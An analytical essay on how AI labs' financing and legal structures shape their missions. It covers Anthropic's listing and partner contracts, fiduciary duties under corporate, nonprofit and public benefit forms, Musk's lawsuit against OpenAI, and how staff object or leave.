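Anthropic sold its largest partners, including Amazon and Google, shares without votes, but it never capped its investors' profits. By June 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion, including $8 billion in notes that could convert into shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. The partners' non-voting shares generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, such as a pension fund, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

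The listing in November 2026 brought in much more. Anthropic and a few existing holders sold shares to the public, and Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion from its portion. Seven technology companies paid another $26.0 billion in a private sale at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner (2026), citing the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion in total after fees.

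Partners had already promised nearly half of the money raised in the private sale. Google's $10 billion purchase reduced its remaining commitment from $20 billion to $10 billion, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards an earlier $5 billion commitment. Anthropic got this money without having to meet the conditions attached to it, so it became less dependent on both companies.

The remaining promises are still conditional. The stakes in the table come from the final prospectus. The contract terms come from Anthropic's earlier filings, as reported by Reuters and in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

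| Partner | What Anthropic has agreed to pay it | Shares | Further money and its conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion for computing by April 2036 | 14.6% of the company | $15 billion, in steps, as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones |
| Google | At least about $114.5 billion for computing by July 2033 | 13.4% of the company | $10 billion, subject to revenue targets and conditions in other computing contracts |
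| Broadcom | $125.2 billion for a five-year lease of computing capacity | About $1 billion bought at the listing | Up to $42 billion in loans, only to pay Broadcom's own rent |
| AMD | Not disclosed | $2.5 billion bought at the listing | $2.5 billion, as Anthropic receives and deploys AMD's chips |

The percentages exclude the extra shares that the banks bought, which lower both slightly. Amazon's stake is above the 12% limit in its contract, perhaps because Amazon can waive that limit. Fortune (2026) had put Google's stake at roughly 14% in June, so Google's share of the company barely changed even though it spent another $10 billion.

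### When the supplier is also the lender

Broadcom has the most roles. It supplies computing equipment, leases it to Anthropic, can lend Anthropic part of the rent, and now owns part of Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom's loans never reach Anthropic as cash. Each loan covers a rent payment and carries 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of rent becomes a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years. The rate rises to 13% for loans during a breach of the agreement.

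Anthropic warned investors of "potential conflicts of interest" in Broadcom's position, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, which carries a Reuters report. Certain defaults could make much of the lease payable at once and limit Anthropic's ability to borrow the money to pay it. Reuters also reported that Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027, so Broadcom would suffer badly too if it pushed Anthropic into financial trouble.

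Anthropic's minimum payments for computing power could affect its safety decisions, even if no supplier ever comments on one. It owes these payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft whether or not it uses the computing power, and it can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them. The minimums for Amazon and Google alone average about $27 billion a year, although the amount may vary from year to year. If Anthropic held back a model for six months because of a worrying test result, it would lose revenue but still owe the same minimum payments. The lost revenue could also make it miss one of Google's targets, and Google could then defer its funding to Anthropic.

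Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. The deal could cost up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but after the first months of 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could then end the deal if demand falls, but SpaceX could also withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing capacity.

The cloud companies also control access to customers. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud providers' online marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors all at once. Pfeffer and Salancik would expect such companies to have influence even without votes. But Zinner rightly adds that contractual rights do not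 prove that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

For now, Anthropic's need for another funding round gives investors less influence over it. Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. The listing would bring its cash to nearly $250 billion, against about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from the end of September. But its long-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, also concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power. Anthropic can therefore risk annoying investors for a year or two, but it cannot go long without fast-growing revenue.

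### Whether the need for capital makes drift inevitable

The University of Auckland's *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit* summarises research by the legal scholars Alexandra Andhov and Ian Murray. They find that OpenAI put safeguards in place at each stage, but that a few large funders, commercial relationships and the need for capital then put pressure on those safeguards. In their view, OpenAI gradually drifted from its mission as a result.

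They also argue that OpenAI's original purpose concerned how the company develops and distributes AI, and that paying for medical research out of its profits does not serve that purpose. This is a serious problem for Taylor's defence of the recapitalisation, because a foundation with $130 billion can do a great deal of good while the company it controls behaves like any other. But the foundation can remove the company's directors, so Andhov goes too far in saying that it has no direct control over the commercial business.

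OpenAI also changed its description of its mission. Ebrahim noticed that its tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The loss of "safely" is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new wording closely follows OpenAI's 2018 charter. The loss of the phrase about financial return matters more. That phrase was no longer true, because OpenAI had by then taken billions of dollars from investors who expected a return.

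One company's history cannot show that drift is inevitable, or even that capital caused it. Strong competitors, an ambitious chief executive and a very popular product also pushed OpenAI in the same direction. Andhov and Murray count OpenAI's agreement to supply AI to the US Department of War as a sign of the risk. Google signed a similar agreement although DeepMind had no outside investors to satisfy, which suggests that a lab can drift without needing to raise capital.

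The claim that drift is inevitable is also hard to test, because its supporters can say of any lab that has kept to its mission that it hasn't drifted yet. A fair counterexample would be a lab that gave up substantial revenue for its mission when it badly needed money, and did not reverse the decision once competitors moved ahead, which would be much stronger evidence than restraint by a rich lab.

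Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon meets part of that test. eWeek's *Anthropic Becomes World’s Most Valuable AI Startup After $965B Valuation Surge* describes the legal battle that followed Anthropic's refusal to remove safeguards against using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The refusal put government business at risk. But investors put $65 billion into Anthropic during the dispute, so it did not have to choose between its safeguards and its funding.

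Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by its own account used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic was then a small company with no significant revenue, and it may have given up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. It released Claude in March 2023, once other companies had similar products, and said the gap between Claude and what was already public had narrowed. Those who claim that competition inevitably wins can cite that release as evidence. Anthropic can reply that it had only meant to avoid speeding up the AI race.

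Anthropic's position has become harder to judge since it began addressing public investors. Mowshowitz thought the October filing played down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Companies write such documents to attract buyers, so what Anthropic does when safety is expensive would be better evidence. If it missed one of Google's revenue targets because it had held back a model, that would be strong evidence that it puts safety ahead of revenue. But outsiders might never learn of it, because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published.

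## What directors owe to investors and to the mission

If Anthropic held back a model and missed one of Google's revenue targets, its directors might have to defend the decision to shareholders who lost money as a result. Directors have a fiduciary duty to act with care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and with loyalty, which means putting the people or purposes they serve ahead of their own interests. A company's legal form determines whom or what its directors serve and who can sue them.

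Suppose a safety test on a finished model gives a worrying result, and the lab's board postpones the release for six months, giving up $3 billion in profit (an invented figure). The table shows the board's likely position under three legal forms, both if it postpones and if it releases the model on time despite the result. The two for-profit columns describe Delaware law because OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, chose it.

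| | Ordinary corporation | Nonprofit | PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the board delay? | Yes, if it can connect the delay to the company's long-term interests | Yes, if the delay serves the charity's purpose | Yes, even for the sake of the mission alone |
| Must the board delay? | Almost never | Perhaps, if a release would clearly defeat the purpose | Almost never |
| Who can sue over a delay? | Any shareholder | The attorney general or a fellow director | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
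| Who can sue over a release? | Any shareholder, for harm to the company | The attorney general or a fellow director | Shareholders with a large enough stake, for neglect of the mission |

### The ordinary corporation

Founders who care about a mission tend to worry about *eBay v. Newmark*, a Delaware case from 2010. Craigslist ran most classified advertisements for free, and its controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, wanted to keep it that way. eBay owned about 28% of Craigslist and had launched a competing site. To stop eBay from ever taking over, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a poison pill, which makes it ruinously expensive for an unwelcome buyer to build up a large stake. They said they were protecting Craigslist's culture of public service. The judge, William Chandler, struck the pill down, holding that people who choose a for-profit company and take in outside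 shareholders can't use the company's powers to defend a purpose that openly rejects making money for those shareholders.

eBay had not asked the court to make Craigslist charge for advertisements, and would probably have lost if it had. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. In 1968 an Illinois court threw out a shareholder's suit against the Chicago Cubs baseball team, whose president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install floodlights although other teams made money from night games. Wrigley reportedly thought of baseball as a daytime sport. For the court it was enough that night games might harm the neighbourhood and so, eventually, the club.

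A board that delays a risky model has a much better business reason than Wrigley had, because an accident could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, note that the business judgment rule protects boards from most suits unless they enrich themselves or say openly that they are not maximising value. An ordinary board can therefore give up $3 billion for safety, provided it records a commercial reason. This is slightly odd for a lab with a mission, because a board that recorded its real motive would be more exposed to lawsuits than one that kept quiet about it.

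The duty to shareholders is less strict than many executives think. When Martin Shkreli's drug company, Turing, raised the price of the medicine Daraprim fifty-fold, Shkreli said that Delaware law required him to maximise the shareholders' return. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, because he could have justified keeping the price down by arguing that a scandal would damage the company. The stricter view is roughly right when a board is selling control of an ordinary company. Since a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon, the board has had to seek the best price it can get in such a sale.

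Corporate law also gives shareholders a limited remedy against recklessness. In 2015, contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell killed three people. In 2019, Delaware's highest court let a shareholder's suit against the directors proceed because they appeared to have had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI lab who never asked for safety results could face a similar suit. But the duty is only to monitor the danger, so a board that reads a worrying result and lawfully releases the model anyway has probably met it.

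### The nonprofit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a nonprofit's directors also owe duties of care and loyalty, but to the charity's purposes. Many lawyers add a duty of obedience, which requires directors to keep to the stated purpose. Others treat this as part of loyalty.

In 1999, a New York judge applied the duty of obedience to the board of the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital. The board wanted to sell the buildings, close the hospital and spend the proceeds on clinics in poorer neighbourhoods. The state's attorney general objected, and the judge refused to approve the sale, partly because the board had been too ready to replace the charity's own work with a different good cause. Andhov and Murray similarly argue that paying for medical research does not serve OpenAI's original purpose. The decision does not bind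 courts in Delaware or California, but it shows that a charity's directors can breach their duty even when their new plan would do good.

A nonprofit board is in a strong position to defend delaying a model, because a charity pursues profit only as a means to its purposes. Before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its partnership agreement also gave the charity's purposes priority over profits, and investors were advised to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to the Harvard chapter. An investor would have had little basis for complaining about a six-month delay.

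The nonprofit is also the only one of these forms that might require directors to delay a release. But OpenAI's founding purpose was that its technology "will benefit the public", and a board could argue that an early release benefits millions of people. The state attorney general would have to prove otherwise, with a small staff that also supervises every other charity in the state. Members of the public normally can't sue.

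### The public benefit corporation

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the PBC rules in eight short sections. Section 362 requires the company to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Section 365 requires directors to balance that benefit against the interests of shareholders and other people, but does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

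Both boards in the example would very likely pass. After a worrying test, a sensible person could approve either a six-month delay or a release with extra monitoring. The directors would lose only if they did something like releasing the model without reading the test report, or taking a private payment to release it early. The law therefore allows a PBC's directors to sacrifice profit for the mission but hardly ever requires them to.

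Section 365 also rules out enforcement by the public. Directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. A person injured by a model could still sue the company for the injury under other laws, but could not demand that the board weigh safety properly in future.

Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and section 367 requires those suing to own at least 2% of the shares together. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough. An ordinary corporation has no such minimum, according to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials. OpenAI is still private, and a 2% stake was worth about $17 billion at the company's August 2026 valuation, so in practice a suit would need the foundation, Microsoft or other very large investors.

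Anthropic's listing greatly reduced the shareholding needed to sue. In May 2026 a plaintiff would have needed about $19 billion of its shares. At the listing price, $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares, would be enough. The hypothetical researcher with 50,000 vested shares could sue alone, and so could many real employees. They would probably lose under the "sound judgment" test, but even an unsuccessful suit can make documents public.

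Even a shareholder who won would be unlikely to get damages from the directors. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance is neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Owning shares does not normally count as a conflict, so a director with $1 billion in stock could vote for an early release and keep this protection.

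Shareholders would also have trouble finding out how well the board was doing. Section 366 requires the company to report to them on the public benefit only every two years, and the company need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress.

According to the Harvard chapter, some legal scholars think the PBC form is nearly redundant because the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary companies who consider other people's interests. That seems right for everyday decisions. The form matters more when a board wants to state its motive openly, resist a hostile shareholder as Craigslist did, or accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's PBC status could also lead some investors to discount the shares. It called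 that status a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation, which is a strange comparison, since OpenAI's commercial company is also a PBC.

### How xAI gave up the form

A company can also stop being a PBC, as xAI did in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that xAI had dropped its benefit status by 9 May 2024, while its founder, Elon Musk, was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI had not announced the change, and it did not have to consult the people its stated public benefit was supposed to help.

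Delaware has made it easier for a company to give up PBC status. Doing so once required the approval of holders of two-thirds of the shares, but legislators removed that requirement in 2020. Now the board and an ordinary majority of the votes can approve the change, unless the charter requires a larger majority.

### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales doubt that a mission written into a charter will hold a company to its purpose, because it is hard to write one that is clear, flexible and enforceable. They also describe a process, amoral drift, by which a company can abandon its scruples even if most of its shareholders share them. Their argument runs as follows:

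1. Profit and harm come from the same decision, and nobody can cheaply undo the harm afterwards. Otherwise shareholders could take the larger profit and pay to repair the damage.
2. Many shareholders care about harm to others, but only when they feel responsible for it.
3. A small shareholder's decision to sell almost never determines who controls the company, so the seller does not feel responsible for what a buyer does with it.
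4. A buyer who cares only about money can pay more than the company is worth with its scruples, drop the scruples, and still make a profit.
5. Shareholders therefore sell to this buyer, including those who would have voted against the change.
6. Directors who want to keep control see this coming and drop the scruples themselves.

In one of their examples, scaled up to millions, a company can make a profit of $100 million without polluting, or $150 million with pollution that does $60 million of harm. Not polluting is better for society, by $100 million to $90 million, and a shareholder who counts a dollar of harm to others as more than 83 cents of their own money would vote for it. A bidder then offers $120 million for the company and says that anyone who holds out will have to accept a lower price later, such as $110 million. A shareholder with 1% gets $1.2 million by selling. If they refuse,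 they get $1.1 million if the bid succeeds and keep shares worth $1 million if it fails. They and all the other shareholders therefore sell, and the bidder pollutes and makes $30 million after paying for the company.

The process does not work in reverse. A buyer who paid $150 million for the polluting company and cleaned it up would own a company worth $100 million. Very few people, however much they care about pollution, will spend $50 million to fix a problem that somebody else caused.

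Hart and Zingales acknowledge the main weakness in this story. Delaware courts have made it very difficult for bidders to threaten holdouts with a much lower price, and poison pills in practice force a bidder to win a vote. In that vote, shareholders who care about harm can reject the bid. Activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign for change, also need votes. The remaining drift comes largely from directors and fund managers who, like Shkreli, believe the law requires them to maximise value.

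The argument also depends on its assumptions about morality. If shareholders refused to do anything they would not want everyone to do, they would not sell to a polluter just because their own shares made no difference. Shareholders' behaviour may also have changed. Hart and Zingales (2022) describe a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure over environmental and social issues, including pressure for actions that may lower a company's market value.

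Shareholders give up less by refusing to pollute when competition pushes prices so low that a clean company can't make money, because polluting would not earn much either. The choice is harder when one of two competitors already pollutes. If the other stays clean, it may lose its customers to the polluter and prevent no harm. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is then acceptable for the clean company to do something bad because somebody else would have done it anyway. AI labs face this question constantly, and many of the people who run them have answered yes, because they think a careful lab at the front is better than a careless one.

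### Whether the labs guarded against the wrong people

Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder who wants to protect a mission could keep the voting shares, entrench a board of like-minded people, or give a large block of shares to a foundation, as the founder of the brewer Carlsberg did. OpenAI and Anthropic both used versions of these ideas to weaken ordinary shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the two companies "may have solved for the wrong variable", because the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers who own a large financial stake and also provide something the company can't replace. A pension fund that dislikes a decision can sell its shares, but researchers can stop the work and a cloud provider can turn off the computers.

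The chapter's main evidence is the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's board had no shareholders to answer to and no duty to make a profit, yet it gave way when staff and Microsoft opposed it. The value of staff equity had nearly tripled since the previous sale, and outside investors were considering writing their stakes down to zero. The chapter admits that its account of people's motives is speculation. It also predicts that turning a lab into a PBC would not help. Section 365 is consistent with this prediction, because the balancing duty binds directors but does not reduce the power of staff or suppliers.

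One reply is that staff with shares don't always push for profit. Employees at Google and DeepMind have opposed military contracts by threatening to leave, and Jacob Coxon gave up a stake in Anthropic to warn about the whole industry. The power to stop work can protect a mission as well as damage it, so the motives of those who hold it matter more than the chapter allows. The chapter may also understate the threat from ordinary investors, which it calls "virtually nonexistent". In October 2024, investors who didn't control OpenAI's board still made their $6.6 billion investment conditional on a new corporate structure.

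The chapter dealt with private companies, but Anthropic has since listed and now has the scattered public shareholders that Hart and Zingales had in mind. Their takeover argument does not apply to Anthropic, because a hostile bidder could buy most of the publicly traded shares and still not elect a majority of the board. But the share price can still influence the board through the staff, who lose money when it falls, and in that respect the chapter's argument is stronger than when it appeared.

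Its proposed remedies have obvious difficulties, most of which it acknowledges. A lab could give staff more shares when it meets safety goals, but somebody has to measure safety, and a researcher whose shares vest in three years won't worry much about a danger that is decades away. A lab could also raise money through low-interest debt that turns into shares if the lab abandons its mission, which would dilute the stakes of the owners who pushed for the change. Few investors want such debt, and it is hard to imagine a lab selling enough of it to pay for a modern lab's computers.

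### Musk's attempt to enforce OpenAI's mission

The public can't sue a board for neglecting its mission, so outside enforcement depends on someone with a special claim. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in a federal court in California in August 2024, and later added Microsoft as a defendant.

Musk's central claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must then use it for that purpose. Musk said the donations were made on the condition that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He also alleged fraud, saying that Altman and Brockman had promised to keep the nonprofit structure while planning to abandon it. His claim of unjust enrichment was that they had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense.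 He accused Microsoft of helping. Claims about competition law, and OpenAI's own claims against Musk, were left for a later phase.

OpenAI (2025) asked the court to reject these claims without a trial, arguing that Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring a claim, and that no charitable trust existed. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2026) disagreed about standing. Only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust until 1964, when the state's supreme court let other people with a "special interest" sue, partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. In 2005 a California court allowed a donor who had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery to sue when the university failed to appoint anyone qualified. Gonzalez Rogers treated Musk like that donor, even though his money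 had passed through intermediaries that legally owned it.

The judge did not decide whether Musk had attached the two conditions, leaving that for trial. The dispute was serious because a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust.

The evidence was embarrassing for both sides. In November 2017 Brockman wrote privately about Musk that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him. But Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which would fund it. Altman also sent Musk the terms of the planned for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither message.

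Those messages were directly relevant to the question that decided the case, which was whether Musk had sued in time. A claim for breach of charitable trust has a three-year time limit, so Musk's came too late if he knew of the breach, or should have known, before August 2021. The limit for unjust enrichment is two years. Musk said that OpenAI had changed gradually and that the full extent of the change became clear only with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI replied that the for-profit company had existed publicly since 2019.

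The trial lasted three weeks and included hours of testimony about Altman's dismissal. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that both claims had been filed too late, as the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported. Their verdict was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The case against Microsoft also failed.

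The jurors in Musk's case against OpenAI answered only questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke it, or whether the company still serves its mission. Both sides have overstated the verdict. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive" and said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) quotes a post in which Musk wrote that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, but no court has found that they stole it.

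Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal would be hard to win, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and she had said substantial evidence supported this one.

The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk's unsuccessful suit sought Altman's removal from the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, and hundreds of billions of dollars. Musk also owned a competitor, and OpenAI said he was suing to sabotage OpenAI. A competitor's claims can be true whatever its motives, and few other people would have both donated enough and been able to afford such a case.

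The time limit makes mission drift especially hard to challenge. Because drift is gradual, a donor who sues at the first sign may not yet have a breach to sue over, while one who waits until the change is obvious may miss the deadline. Donors to other charities can cite Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning on standing, although it does not bind other judges. It would be little help against Anthropic, which has raised its money from investors and so has no donors who could claim that it broke a charitable trust.

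## How staff object, and what happens when they leave

Courts have rarely made a lab keep to its mission, so a lot depends on its staff. An employee who thinks the lab is going wrong can leave, or stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and argued that making exit easier can weaken voice.

### Why easy exit can weaken voice

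Hirschman got the idea from Nigeria, where the state railway ran badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. He thought competition had made the railway less likely to improve, contrary to what economists would expect, because the customers who switched to lorries were the ones who would have complained most loudly. The state covered the railway's losses, so losing those customers did its managers little harm. Schools can have the same trouble when the parents who care most about teaching are the first to move their children elsewhere.

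Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. It keeps critics at the organisation long enough to argue for changes, which Hirschman calls voice. However, managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, so voice works best when people could leave but prefer to stay.

Quitting a lab does not protect a researcher from a catastrophe its models might cause, because the harm would reach everyone. That is a reason to stay and argue, and it gets stronger as the danger grows, so a conscientious person can always justify staying. Hirschman was thinking of the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues got used to their objections. President Johnson reportedly greeted one doubter, Bill Moyers, with "here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Colleagues could likewise listen politely to a lab's best-known safety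 advocate and then carry on as before.

### Why AI researchers can leave so easily

Few employees can leave their jobs as easily as AI researchers. Rivals recruit them constantly, and an 1872 California law voids almost all non-compete clauses. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic can resign on Friday and start at a competitor on Monday, as long as they take no trade secrets. DeepMind's staff in London have less freedom, because British courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete clause.

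AI researchers can leave a lab easily, but speaking up is risky because the lab can dismiss them at will. Tenured professors find it harder to leave, since openings at the same level are rare and a move often takes a year, but the university can't easily dismiss them for speaking out. Hirschman's theory predicts that they will stay and complain. Ordinary corporate employees may take months to find a comparable job, and most American employers can dismiss staff at will. Many of these employees keep quiet.

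Rival labs often replace the shares researchers forfeit when they leave, but universities and safety nonprofits can't, so researchers can move between labs at little cost but lose a lot of money if they leave the industry.

### How departures change a lab's staff

A lab's priorities can drift without anyone there changing their mind. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, 500 of whom are committed, meaning that they would put the mission ahead of growth (all the numbers in this example are invented). Each year 20% of the committed staff leave, compared with 10% of the others, and the lab replaces everyone who goes. In the first year it loses 100 committed people and 50 others. If half of the 150 new hires are committed, the lab starts its second year with 475 committed staff. In general, if C is the number of committed staff and h is the committed share of new hires, the number a year later is

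0.8C + h(100 + 0.1C).

The table compares this with a lab where everyone leaves at the same rate, 15% a year, but only a quarter of new hires are committed. The last column combines faster departures with a lower share of committed hires.

| | Committed staff leave faster | Fewer new hires are committed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| After 2 years | 454 | 431 | 386 |
| After 5 years | 407 | 361 | 279 |
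| After 10 years | 366 | 299 | 195 |

Together, hiring and departures reduce the share of committed staff from half of the lab to 28% in five years. Hiring contributes more to the fall, although departures get more press coverage. If the lab also doubled in size every year, the share would fall to 28% in only two years.

Labs don't publish departure rates by motive, so nobody knows how well this example fits them. The people who resign may be the least patient staff rather than the most committed. If committed staff left at a lower rate than others, which is possible at Anthropic, departures would strengthen the mission instead. Head counts also don't measure influence. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the Superalignment team lost the people best able to argue for it.

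Staff threats to leave can also protect a mission, as they did for a time at DeepMind, but only if managers know about the threat before they decide, believe it, and would regret the loss. They might not regret losing a persistent critic. Hirschman noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, which silenced them at home. The largest such threat at an AI lab, the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023, was meant to bring back a chief executive and had little to do with safety policy.

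### Leaving to found a rival

Some researchers have left to build the lab they wanted. The group that founded Anthropic left OpenAI around the end of 2020. OpenAI said at the time that the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Dario Amodei has since said that the group wanted more attention to safety as models grew, and that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. Press reports attributed the departures to OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, but Amodei denies that the deal was the cause. Later accounts also describe personal conflicts with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman.

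Their departure may have made OpenAI less cautious, because it lost several of its leading safety researchers and gained a competitor. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Anthropic did have one but was holding off on releasing it. If this account is right, people who left to make AI development more careful helped to start the race they had feared.

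There is also evidence that Anthropic pushed OpenAI towards caution. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and OpenAI published a similar framework three months later. Governments were asking for such documents at the time, so Anthropic's example was probably only part of the reason.

Sutskever's reasons for founding Safe Superintelligence are less clear. Its founders said in June 2024 that having one goal and one product would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. That sounds like a criticism of OpenAI, but Sutskever's farewell message a month earlier had expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI safely. Sutskever had also voted to dismiss Altman, who was then reinstated, so the new company may have been a protest or a fresh start. One of its founders, Daniel Gross, left for Meta about a year later.

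When Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, she said she wanted time for her own exploration. Her next company, Thinking Machines Lab, promised AI that people could understand and customise more easily, and more open sharing of research. It presented this as a different approach to building AI, with little direct criticism of OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, but said that OpenAI had supported such work. He left Anthropic within six months, and later signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by AI staff, as chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

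None of these founders publicly named a specific decision that OpenAI could have reversed to keep them. This is a common weakness of resigning as a way to object. Managers learn that someone is unhappy, but they can choose whichever explanation suits them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Former staff can still speak about a company, and often know more about it than any outsider. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the agreement secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting AI's development, refused to sign and later said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

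The arrangement also made it harder for staff still at OpenAI to object, because they could not learn why their colleagues had left. Kelsey Piper revealed it in Vox in May 2024. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then reported that his signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Kokotajlo's private refusal had not changed the policy, but the news coverage led OpenAI to drop the terms in less than a week and release most former staff from them. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, though it had not tied them to vested shares, and said it was removing them.

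In April 2025 nine former OpenAI employees joined a group of more than 30 people who wrote to California's attorney general opposing the company's restructuring (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The next month OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It credited talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general, so the letter was at most one influence. It still made sense to write to the attorney general, who could block the plan, because OpenAI's managers had little reason to drop it themselves.

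### The right to warn

In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter known as "A Right to Warn". They wanted labs to stop punishing criticism, set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, support open debate, and let staff go public if other channels failed. Seven of the thirteen gave their names, according to Fingaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

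Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signers for calling the company reckless without offering many details. The complaint was fair from a reader's point of view, but the signers argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report crimes or regulatory breaches, and few rules covered the dangers that worried the signers.

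California filled part of this gap with SB 53, a law on advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026. It protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Labs can't punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Staff can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.

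The law would not help an employee who thinks the lab is neglecting its mission lawfully, such as by giving safety research too little computing power. It also doesn't protect employees who go to the press, the tactic that worked against the exit agreements.

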